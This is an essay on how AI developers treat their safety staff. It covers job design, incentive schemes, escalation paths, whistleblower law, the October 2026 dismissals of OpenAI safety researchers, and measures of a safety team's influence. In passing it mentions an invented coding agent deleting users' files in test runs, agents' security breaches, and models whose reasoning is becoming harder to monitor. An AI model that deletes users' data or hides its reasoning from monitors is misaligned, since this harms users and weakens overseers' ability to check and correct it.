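The multiplication is the weakest part of the model. Hackman and Oldham tested it on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The multiplied score correlated at 0.46 with internal motivation and a simple sum of the five ratings at 0.51, a difference they considered negligible. *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001) recommends using the sum. It cites an analysis of nearly 200 studies in which the sum predicted work outcomes better, and a study of 1,193 Ontario workers that found little support for multiplying. But a study of 94 nursing staff favoured the multiplied score.

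If the ratings are added, the evaluator's job is moderately less motivating than the developer's (21 against 27), and better feedback closes half the gap. Raising any feature by one point increases the total equally, so the company should start with whichever is easiest to improve, which for most evaluators is probably feedback. If the ratings are multiplied, the company should start with feedback because it has the lowest rating.

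The main reason to redesign safety jobs is to make them better jobs to have, since the changes are unlikely to produce much better evaluations. Boonzaier and colleagues found that the five features were strongly linked to how satisfied and motivated people felt, but only weakly linked to job performance and absence. Even the strong links may be somewhat inflated, because in many of the underlying studies the same employees rated both their jobs and their feelings, often on one questionnaire.

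### What review teams lack

Agile software teams seem to do well on most of these features. Tessem and Maurer (2007) interviewed developers and business representatives on a project with 70 people, 30 of them developers, building software for the oil and gas industry. The project used Scrum, a common agile method, and kept adapting it. Tessem and Maurer concluded that even a team this large could give its developers autonomy, variety, significance, feedback and whole tasks to complete, and that the developers were motivated and satisfied.

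For *Using Agile Practices to Influence Motivation within IT Project Teams* (2011), McHugh, Conboy and Lang interviewed 17 people in two Scrum teams, one based mainly in Ireland and the other in Sweden. Planning meetings gave the developers clear goals and a say in who did what, and one developer liked starting "from a new page every two weeks." At daily stand-ups, short meetings where everyone reports progress, colleagues could see what each person had finished. The Swedish team also used these meetings to thank people. Its customer reviewed the completed software at the meeting that closed each cycle, and the manager responsible for the product thought this was a huge motivator.

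The same practices also discouraged people. Some developers felt they had to show progress every day, even when they were waiting for a customer's decision. Stand-ups sometimes lasted over an hour, and after two years some members of the Irish team found them a chore. Spending a day analysing a problem and having nothing tangible to report was also dispiriting.

*Job Satisfaction in Agile Development Teams* (Tripp, Riemenschneider and Thatcher, 2016) tested the connection statistically in a survey of software professionals. Greater use of agile practices was associated with higher job satisfaction, and the relationship varied with how much autonomy people felt they had. The survey cannot rule out that satisfied teams are simply more willing to adopt new practices, but its results agree with the interviews, which makes the link more believable.

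A safety team that reviews other people's models lacks much of what the developers in these studies enjoyed. It rarely delivers anything on its own schedule, because its busy periods depend on when others finish a release candidate. Its results are also hard to see. When a model passes 300 runs of a test, the evaluator has done a full week's work but has little to report, like the developer who analysed a problem and found nothing. The safety team also has less say over its tasks than an agile team, because the company's framework lists many of the tests it must run.

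There is little direct evidence about testers or security reviewers in agile organisations. McHugh and colleagues could not interview the Irish team's two quality assurance staff, who were based in India and left soon after the study began. *Job satisfaction in agile information systems development* (2023) comes closest to a review team's position, because it studied employees who work with agile teams from outside them. Agile practices improved these employees' job satisfaction, and collaboration with the team was crucial to it. These employees usually want the team to deliver, but a safety reviewer may want it to delay a release, so the collaboration may be harder to maintain.

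Giving evaluators something of their own to finish would be more useful than copying an agile team's meetings. Those meetings would probably do little for them and might make things worse, because a daily stand-up would remind them how little they had to show. A manager could reserve one day a week for work that the evaluators choose, and ask them to complete a small piece of it every two weeks, such as a new test or a repair to one that keeps crashing. At the end of each cycle they could show it to the researchers who will use it, much as the Swedish team did with its customer. The manager has to keep that day free even in the weeks before a launch, or the evaluators will learn that their own work comes last.

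### Why prevention earns little credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains the problem using case studies of companies that had tried to improve how they made or developed products. A team's output depends on how many hours it works and how good its tools and methods are. When results fall short, managers can push people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Pushing gets results at once, while improvement takes time away from production and raises output only later.

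People under pressure therefore skip maintenance and training. Output rises at first, because the damage takes time to appear, then falls as tools and methods decay. Managers respond with more pressure. Repenning and Sterman called this the capability trap. Managers may not notice it, since output did rise when they pushed, and they may conclude that staff had been slacking before.

A safety team can fall into the same trap. Suppose five evaluators work a total of 200 hours a week. They spend 40 hours maintaining their test software and 160 hours running tests that take 10 hours each, so they finish 16 tests a week. Before a big launch their manager asks for more, so they drop the maintenance and finish 20. If the neglected software then makes them 3% less productive each week, after eight weeks they will be finishing fewer than 16 tests a week (20 × 0.97^8 ≈ 15.7). They will be spending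 every hour on testing by then, and their manager will remember that they once finished 20.

Safety staff are more likely to get credit for handling a crisis than for preventing one. When an engineer stays up all night to withdraw a harmful update, people notice, and the chief executive may thank her by name. When her colleague finds a similar flaw during training and gets someone to change the scoring that afternoon, there is no visible crisis for anyone to notice. If the company promotes only the first engineer, others will learn that handling crises well helps their careers.

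Managers have some reason, however, to be sceptical when safety staff claim credit for prevention. A year without a disaster may mean that the safety team prevented one, or that none was ever likely. A factory that prevents defects can eventually point to a lower defect rate, but catastrophes are too rare for a safety team to show a similar drop. Safety staff who want credit for prevention therefore need better evidence than the absence of a disaster.

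For more common problems, safety teams can often estimate what they prevented. In the eight-week calendar above, an invented coding agent deleted other users' files in 6 of 300 test runs before the researchers changed its training. If customers would have given it 50,000 similar tasks a week, the fix prevented roughly 1,000 deletions a week. The estimate is rough because testers often choose harder situations than customers meet, but it is easier to appreciate than a clean test result. A team can also keep the uncorrected checkpoint and show both versions running to the people who decide on promotions. To see what its new safeguards would catch, OpenAI did something similar by replaying sessions in which a model had misbehaved.

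Meeting the people their work protects may also motivate safety staff. In one experiment, newly hired fundraisers who learned how their work helped others brought in about twice as many pledges in their first week as a control group. An evaluator who tests for cyberattacks could spend an afternoon with the staff of a hospital that has suffered one. The effect may not carry over to evaluators, because testing models is more complex than raising money and the experiment measured results in new hires' first week. But a visit takes only an afternoon, and evaluators otherwise spend most of their time reading transcripts.

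### Burnout and colleagues who avoid the work

Responsible AI teams have had these problems for longer than frontier safety teams. In their review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues cite 18 that describe practitioners' frustration with too little time, staff or organisational support. Eight report that colleagues chose other work, often because it came with more resources, and six connect burnout to understaffing. These counts of studies do not show what share of practitioners have each problem.

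Understaffing wears people out because they take on work outside their own jobs. A software engineer who tests models for bias might also run user interviews and answer questions from the policy team, since companies are especially slow to hire people for design, user research and policy. The jobs that do exist in those areas are often insecure. Managers tend to assign engineers to the core model first. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report more dedicated responsible AI roles, but responsible AI teams are still far smaller than the teams that build the models.

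Safety staff may find long hours easier to bear when their work has an effect. *How an Agile Software Process Increases Developers’ Job Satisfaction*, by Riedl, Öttl and colleagues, treats stress as an imbalance between the effort people feel they put in and the reward they feel they get. On this view, an evaluator who works through two weekends and sees a dangerous behaviour removed from the model may be less stressed than one who works normal hours on reports that nobody opens. Hiring more staff would reduce the effort required of each evaluator, but it would not get the reports read.

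Many practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also felt unable to do the work to their own standard, and some feared it was becoming a box-ticking exercise. This is hard on people who chose the job because they care about the outcome, and giving them more forms is likely to make it worse.

Practitioners used to write documentation mostly on their own initiative and with little reward. Deng and colleagues report that some companies now consider good documentation of model evaluations when judging employees' performance, and that this has kept people working at a laborious task. This promising finding rests on only two studies, but it suggests that a company can get unglamorous work done by counting it toward performance, at least when someone checks the quality. Mentors and communities of colleagues who do similar work also helped practitioners learn on the job, but a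 lone evaluator in a research group has neither unless the company arranges them.

Safety staff's incentives can also conflict with their job. Rakova and colleagues point out that responsible AI staff are supposed to change their organisation while building a career in it, and that the organisation may not reward change. An embedded tester faces the same conflict if her research manager decides whether she is promoted.

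### Recognition at AI developers

AI developers publish little about how they promote or reward safety staff, so most of this section is reasoning about incentives, with a few public cases.

#### Promotion

Technology companies often promote engineers for their impact, which managers can easily measure by features launched and number of users. That measure counts against an evaluator who persuades the company to hold back a model. The company can write separate criteria for safety work. It might promote someone for building a test that other teams adopt, for a finding that changed a training run, or for a careful judgement that a model was safe to release. Evaluators should not have to find a problem to be rewarded, so the last criterion matters. The promotion committee also needs people who understand safety work, since product managers may read "found no evidence of dangerous capability"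 as a lack of accomplishment.

The people who build models can share responsibility for safety too. OpenAI, for example, has proposed including safety cases in research leaders' performance reviews. A research manager whose promotion depends partly on the safety case has a reason to welcome testers who find its weaknesses early, but also a reason to prefer testers who find none, so someone outside her reporting line should judge the case.

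Promotion can take people away from the work they enjoy. In April 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led OpenAI's Preparedness team since the previous July, announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare applications. He wrote that management had left him more and more disconnected from hands-on work. He had been a manager since 2009, so his complaint was not mainly about safety. But a company may keep some experienced evaluators in the work they do best if they can reach senior pay without managing anyone.

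#### Authorship and launch credit

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) listed the people who had worked on its system card and safety alongside those who had trained the model. This is easy to do and helps staff prove their contribution to a future employer. It works less well for people whose best results are secret. A biologist who discovers that a model can fill a gap in instructions for making a pathogen should not publish the details, so her public record may look thin beside that of a colleague who studies chatbots' politeness. An internal record of confidential findings, which promotion committees can read, would partly make up for this. Staff should also be able to leave their names off public credits, since people may blame a named evaluator if the model later causes harm.

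AI developers celebrate launches, and safety staff left out of the announcement will notice. But if they get credit only for launches, they lose it whenever they advise waiting. The evaluators who found the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra had no launch to celebrate in October, although their work was arguably more useful than if the model had passed. The company could instead thank people when it decides whether to release a model, whatever it decides.

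#### Staff and computing power

Resources affect motivation, because an evaluator who has to wait a week for computing power has little control over her own work. Staff also judge what their employer values by the resources they are given. In the best-known case of a company failing to follow through on a promise of resources, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received this and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned, he wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute."

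The wording left room for disappointment, because a fifth spread over four years could mean 5% in each year, or nothing for three years and all of it in the fourth. A team can hold its employer to a more specific promise, such as a fixed number of processor hours each month that only a named executive can reduce, and only in writing. The promise should apply to the work as well as the team, so that it survives a reorganisation.

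In August 2026 Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to help strengthen its alignment and security work. A move this large shows the rest of the company, more convincingly than most speeches could, that this work can take people away from products. It also makes more work for the staff already there. If each newcomer needs four hours of help a week from an experienced colleague, 150 newcomers need 600 hours, the full working week of 15 people. The newcomers may also worry about their prospects, especially if their old managers still write their reviews or if promotions depend only on product launches. If they return to product work after a few months, someone else has to maintain what they built. It is too early to judge how the move has affected safety staff, and the number of engineers reassigned is a poor measure of that effect.

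### Rewards and how people game them

A company could pay the safety team a bonus for every release it stops, but this would reward false alarms as well as courage. If one model in ten is too dangerous to release, an evaluator who stops all ten collects ten bonuses for one useful warning, and executives soon learn to ignore her. If the company pays a bonus for each launch instead, the evaluator earns most by approving everything.

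Many employees of AI developers already have a milder version of the launch bonus, because they own shares that gain value when the company does well. A company could pay its most senior reviewers more in cash and less in shares. These reviewers would miss out on gains if the shares rose sharply, and some might turn down the job. The change makes most sense for the few people whose recommendation can delay a launch.

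Rewarding evaluators for being right would reward even someone who approves every model, because that person will be right nine times out of ten. A better method is to have the evaluator estimate, before each launch, the probability that a specified problem, such as a public method for getting around a safeguard, will appear within three months. The company then squares the difference between the estimate and the result, counting the result as 1 if the problem appears and 0 if it does not. The evaluator's score is the average of these squares across launches, and a lower score is better.

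The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards evaluators for telling risky launches from safe ones, and they cannot improve it on average by exaggerating. Suppose the problem follows one launch in ten. An evaluator who always says 0% averages 0.10, and one who always says 10% averages 0.09. Someone who says 50% before the bad launch and 5% before the others averages about 0.03. The score works only for problems common enough to count. An evaluator who predicts trouble and gets it fixed would also score badly, so the company should score only the launches that went ahead without the change she asked for.

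| Reward for | How staff can game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a release | Object to everything | Pay nothing for the decision itself |
| Shipping on time | Run easy tests, describe borderline results gently | Exclude reviewers from launch bonuses |
| Number of serious findings | Split one problem into five reports | Have a colleague from another team group related reports |
| Good documentation | Write long reports that hide the main point | Ask readers whether the report helped them decide |
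| Accurate forecasts | Choose problems that are easy to predict | Let someone else choose the problems |
| Quality of work, judged by peers | Praise friends and expect praise in return | Draw cases at random and include a reviewer from outside the team |

The quality of the work is probably the best basis for pay and promotion. Twice a year, two experienced evaluators could review a random sample of a colleague's tests without knowing whether the company released the models. They would assess whether each test could have found the problem it was meant to find, and whether the report made clear what remained uncertain. This takes skilled people several days, and in a small team the reviewers will often guess whose work they are reading. The other measures are still useful for spotting problems, but a company should not tie much pay to any of them.

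## Handling disagreement, dissent and departures

A safety employee who does her job well will sometimes conclude that the company is about to make a serious mistake. She can argue against it inside the company, take her concern to someone outside, or leave. The company gains most when she argues internally, because it can still change the decision, but only if her objection reaches someone who has to answer it.

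According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that quick testing was necessary to meet the release dates. The account is third-hand, since Constantin took it from a congressional letter that cited The New York Times, and it is unclear how specific the warnings were. If the account is accurate, a hotline would have added little, because the employees had already told the right people and received a reply. They would have needed someone with less stake in the schedule to weigh their warning against the release dates.

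### A working escalation path

An escalation path is a set of rules for taking a disagreement to more senior people. A good one has five parts: a written objection, a named person who must answer it, a deadline, access to the board and protection from retaliation.

In the eight-week calendar above, the safety team delivers its recommendation on Monday 1 March and executives decide on Wednesday. Suppose the team recommends launching the coding agent, but one evaluator disagrees because nobody has tested it on shared company drives. On Monday afternoon she writes a page stating what she expects to go wrong, what evidence she has, what she wants done and what result would change her mind. The head of research has to answer in writing by Wednesday morning. If he rejects the objection, she can send both documents to a designated member of the board's safety committee, who has until Thursday evening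 to ask for a delay. If either misses the deadline, the launch is postponed until they answer, so that a busy executive can't defeat the objection by ignoring it.

The rule also lets one worried person hold up a launch. If 40 safety staff each have a 2% chance of objecting to any given model, and decide independently, about 55% of launches will face at least one objection (1 − 0.98^40). The company can keep objections manageable by requiring a second signature from someone who has worked on the model, and by answering weak objections in a paragraph.

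The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal process for staff who disagree with a technical decision. A small panel reviews the written objection, and the employee can suggest panel members and appeal the result to a more senior official. Such a review is too slow for most model launches, but an AI developer could still let the objector propose one of the reviewers.

A dissenter needs her own route to the board because the board may otherwise hear only the executives' account of her objection. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published questions to OpenAI about when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the agents' breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. A board that keeps its own record of objections could answer both questions quickly.

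Protection from retaliation is the hardest part to provide, because a company can often find another reason to dismiss someone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said the company's human resources staff had warned him for sharing a memo about weak security with board members. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, discusses his account. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

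A similar dispute followed OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reported that she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, and that she called the allegation "absolutely false". The timing fits both accounts. A company could make its account more believable by having a director review the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety objection.

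### What the law and company policies provide

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them or a colleague with the power to investigate.

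An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. An older California law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking.

OpenAI told reporters in 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether OpenAI followed the anti-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers, and who oversaw its reporting channels. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later that year.

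| Part of the path | SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Written objection | Large developers must offer covered staff an anonymous channel | Both have offered one |
| Named person who answers | None | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer under version 2 of its policy; none in OpenAI's 2025 framework |
| Deadline | Monthly updates to the person who reported | None in either framework |
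| Access to the board | Officers and directors receive reports at least quarterly | Anthropic's version 2 sent reports about the officer's own conduct to the board |
| Protection | Bans retaliation for the disclosures described above | Both promise not to retaliate |

SB 53's rules suit an employee who has discovered misconduct better than one who thinks a launch is premature. If the evaluator in the example reported her concern on 1 March, the first monthly update could arrive weeks after the launch. She might also lack evidence that the company had broken a law or that file deletions could kill anyone. The rules therefore do not replace an escalation path for technical disagreements.

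The law also protects less than some insiders requested in 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press or private safety groups. That limit is reasonable, since an employee may misjudge what a competitor could learn from a document, but it makes effective internal channels more important.

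### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get AI companies to preserve monitorability, which includes being able to check a model's reasoning by reading the notes it writes as it works. Wang had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

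On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to the Hindustan Times story, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had helped METR with its investigation. About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

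#### The researchers' account

All three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and they deny being The Information's source. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave the way he had communicated with METR as the reason, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his monitorability proposal with Greenblatt. According to the researchers' open letter, quoted in Financial Express, Balesni checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

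Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she said she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she said, told the executive immediately.

Korbak believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni believes the company punished all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

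#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter covered. They said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns, that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith.

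According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself. OpenAI agreed with the researchers about preserving monitorability and working with outside assessors. It declined to give details because it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

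#### Comparing the accounts

The two sides agree that some of the researchers used disappearing messages and that Wang had access to the inbox. They disagree about whether anyone shared information that OpenAI considered secret, and about why it dismissed them. No published evidence settles either question.

Privacy is a good reason for OpenAI to say little in public, but it does not explain why, as the researchers claim, the company gave them no written reasons. Fear of a lawsuit or reluctance to describe a secret in a letter might explain that. The researchers' denials also have limits, because Balesni could honestly have removed everything he thought was sensitive and still left in something OpenAI wanted to protect.

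Both explanations could be partly true, for instance if OpenAI found real violations but would have forgiven them in less outspoken employees. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other staff who did similar things. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the messages cannot explain much about the firings. Balesni allowed for a more innocent explanation, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wishes it had been a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

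Since the three cases differ, OpenAI could also have been right about one person and wrong about another.

The researchers' contact with outside groups probably had no legal protection. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably should not be one. He withheld judgement on whether the dismissals were right. But the three researchers had also raised concerns internally, and Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. SB 53 could protect those conversations if they concerned a grave enough danger. If a court found that the conversations had contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

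#### Confidentiality and clear rules

OpenAI has good reasons to guard its model designs. A competitor could copy an architecture from a short description, and a less careful developer might then build a dangerous model sooner. The Free Press Journal also reported that police had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a room where OpenAI held sensitive meetings. Disappearing messages make a suspected leak harder to investigate, even when the people using them have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's agreement with METR also keeps model architectures secret.

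A company can protect such secrets without leaving staff to guess what they may say. According to the researchers' letter, OpenAI was still writing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so Korbak may have broken a rule that nobody had explained to him. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, called the passage containing this request "a key early test".

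A one-page policy could name the approved outside contacts and messaging tools, list what staff must never share, and identify someone who answers questions within a day. The developer should not discipline an employee who asked first and followed the answer, even if the answer was wrong.

#### What happened next

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. They asked him to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

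The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but in November the company named METR one of its four embedded assessors. However, HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted which employees some assessors could speak to freely.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. The opening of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, so the suit is unlikely to settle whether the dismissals were lawful.

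Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. This is second-hand, and frightened employees may be more likely than others to contact him. But a lack of public confirmation would not show that he was wrong, because people who are afraid to speak rarely say so in public. Under the EU's Code of Practice, one way to check is to survey staff anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. OpenAI could run such a survey and publish the results, including the share of staff who declined to answer.

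### What departures show

Some people leave a safety team for a competitor, some want a change and some give no reason, so a departure is not always a protest against the company, though people often treat it as one. The table describes seven people who had worked on safety or policy.

| Person | Left | Stated reason | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI | Protest |
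| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products, and his team lacked computing power | Protest, then a competitor |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Limits on what he could publish, among other reasons | Partly protest |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, November 2024 | Wanted something new after almost seven years | Ordinary turnover, then a competitor |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | A world "in peril", and the difficulty of acting on values | Partly protest |
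| Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI, July 2026 | None in press reports | Unclear |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Fear that AI could wipe out humanity | Protest |

Leike's case shows why the categories overlap. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point". He joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI. Someone can therefore move to a competitor to protest one company's approach without objecting to building the kind of models both companies develop.

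The reasons people give for leaving are imperfect evidence of why they left. Someone who hopes to be rehired may keep a complaint private, while someone leaving for better pay may cite principles. A reason is more believable when the person gives something up to act on it. Kokotajlo, for example, gave up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth so that he could criticise OpenAI.

Sharma's reasons were less specific. 10News reported that he referred to wider dangers and suggested that it was hard to let principles guide actions. Neither reason identifies a decision that Anthropic could have changed.

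Complaints about limits on publishing are more useful, because several people have made them and a company can act on them. Obsolete reports that Brundage gave these limits as one reason for leaving. Kokotajlo told Fortune that people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. Windows Central, relaying a WIRED story, later reported that at least two more researchers had left with concerns about how guarded OpenAI was about its research. A company could set a deadline for reviewing each paper and require written reasons for blocking one.

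Employees outside safety teams also protest. In 2026 one OpenAI researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. PC Gamer (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware work, left over the possible use of AI for surveillance and for weapons that kill without human authorisation. A company that looked for dissent only in its safety team would miss such objections.

The number of departures is hard to interpret without a comparison. Kokotajlo counted about 14 departures by August 2024 among some 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI. If 15% of researchers normally left each year, the company would expect to lose only four or five of 30. But people often follow a manager or close colleague out, so a small team can lose many members at once. OpenAI also lost senior people outside safety in 2024, including its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Figures for other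 researchers over the same period would show whether safety staff were unusually likely to leave, but OpenAI has not published any.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline, leaving it (exit) and staying to try to change it (voice). The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. But departures can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go.

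Suppose three of a developer's 12 evaluators would sign an objection to a rushed launch. If two of them resign in protest, the third has no one left to sign with. The company may replace them with people who are just as willing to object, but such people may not apply after seeing two evaluators resign.

Staff who resign can still add to outside pressure on a company. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity unless they signed agreements not to criticise it, and the company then dropped the practice. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had helped draw attention to the practice. Former employees later opposed OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control, in an open letter and in a court brief that Fortune described. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, after talks with the attorneys general of California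 and Delaware, so the former staff were one influence among several.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman publicly supported pacing AI development. His warning drew wide attention, but METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the public, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the earlier letter. It is therefore hard to tell how much difference his resignation made.

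Outside pressure works best on questions that outsiders can understand, such as whether a contract silences former staff, and is a poor way to correct the scoring in next week's training run. Confidentiality agreements may prevent a former employee from sharing the details that would make her warning convincing. Hirschman pointed out that people cannot fully leave an organisation whose failures affect everyone. A researcher who quits an AI developer would still live with the consequences of a dangerous release, which gives her a reason to stay and argue, or to keep arguing after she leaves.

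Safety employees who stay at a company despite their doubts also risk losing influence. Hirschman described how US officials during the Vietnam War accepted doubters as in-house critics, whose objections became predictable and easy to discount. The same could happen to a safety employee who objects to every launch, or to a colleague whom the company always asks to write the dissenting report. Rotating who writes that report would help, as would recording which objections later proved correct.

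When safety staff leave, someone outside their reporting line should ask about any objections the company never answered and send these to the board's safety committee. Each open finding also needs a new owner before its author's last day. The same questions are worth asking again six months later, when the person who left has a new job and less reason to hold back.

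## Checking whether the team has influence

A company can give its safety team a senior leader, a veto and a route to the board, and still ignore most of what the team finds. Checking whether the team has influence requires following individual findings through the company's records to see what each one changed. A board member can ask for the most serious findings, an auditor can trace a sample, and an employee can trace her own findings.

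### Five measures

A well-run developer already keeps most of the records that these measures need.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Change rate | Serious findings that led the company to change training, safeguards, access or the launch date, divided by all serious findings that year |
| Lead time | Working days between the delivery of a finding and the decision it was meant to inform |
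| Test completion | Tests finished before the launch decision, divided by tests in the original plan |
| Explained overrides | Overrides with reasons written before launch, divided by all overrides |
| Resources per release | Safety staff and computing power, each divided by the number of releases |

The change rate comes closest to measuring influence. The other measures help explain a low rate. A team may change little because its findings arrive late, it dropped tests, executives overrule it, or it has too few people.

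Even the change rate can overstate influence, because developers may have planned a change before the safety team asked for it. An auditor can check dated engineering records for this. For launches, executives could also write down what they plan to release, to whom and when, before they read the safety team's report. If their final decisions always match these plans, the reports probably have little effect.

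### An invented year

Suppose a developer releases six models in a year and its safety team reports 40 findings. The developer fixes 24 before release, restricts access in response to 6, delays a launch in response to 2, and accepts the other 8 as they are. Its acceptance rate is 20% (8 ÷ 40), so 80% of the findings led to a fix, restricted access or a delay.

A board member might find that reassuring until she sees the same findings sorted by severity.

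| Severity | Findings | Fixed before release | Restricted access | Delay | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 63% |
| Moderate | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 17% |
| Minor | 20 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| All | 40 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The company fixes nearly every minor problem but accepts most of the severe ones. If all eight accepted findings had been minor, the overall rate would still be 20%, although the company would have acted on every severe and moderate finding. The change rate should therefore cover only serious findings. For the severe findings here, it is 3 out of 8, or 38%. One different decision would change that figure by 12.5 percentage points, so the board should read the eight severe cases instead of relying on the percentage.

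Accepting a finding can be reasonable, and the safety team may agree to it. For example, the team might have agreed to accept two of the five severe findings because an existing monitor caught the behaviour, and objected to accepting the other three. If executives overruled all three objections but wrote down their reasons for only two, the rate of explained overrides is 2 out of 3, and the board should ask about the third.

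Suppose the five accepted severe findings reached executives a median of 2 working days before the launch decision, and the rest a median of 15. Earlier testing might then help more than a stronger veto. But some dangerous abilities appear only in the release candidate, so the team may not have been able to report them sooner.

Test completion should also be broken down by type of test. The team finished 96 of its 120 planned tests, or 80%. It completed 88 of the 90 automated tests but only 8 of the 30 that needed experts, because the testing windows were too short. The 22 unfinished expert tests may be the ones most likely to reveal an unfamiliar danger.

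Meanwhile the team grew from 10 people to 12, so the company could truthfully announce a 20% increase in safety staff. But it made six releases, up from four the year before, so safety staff per release fell from 2.5 to 2.

### Two developers that blocked no release

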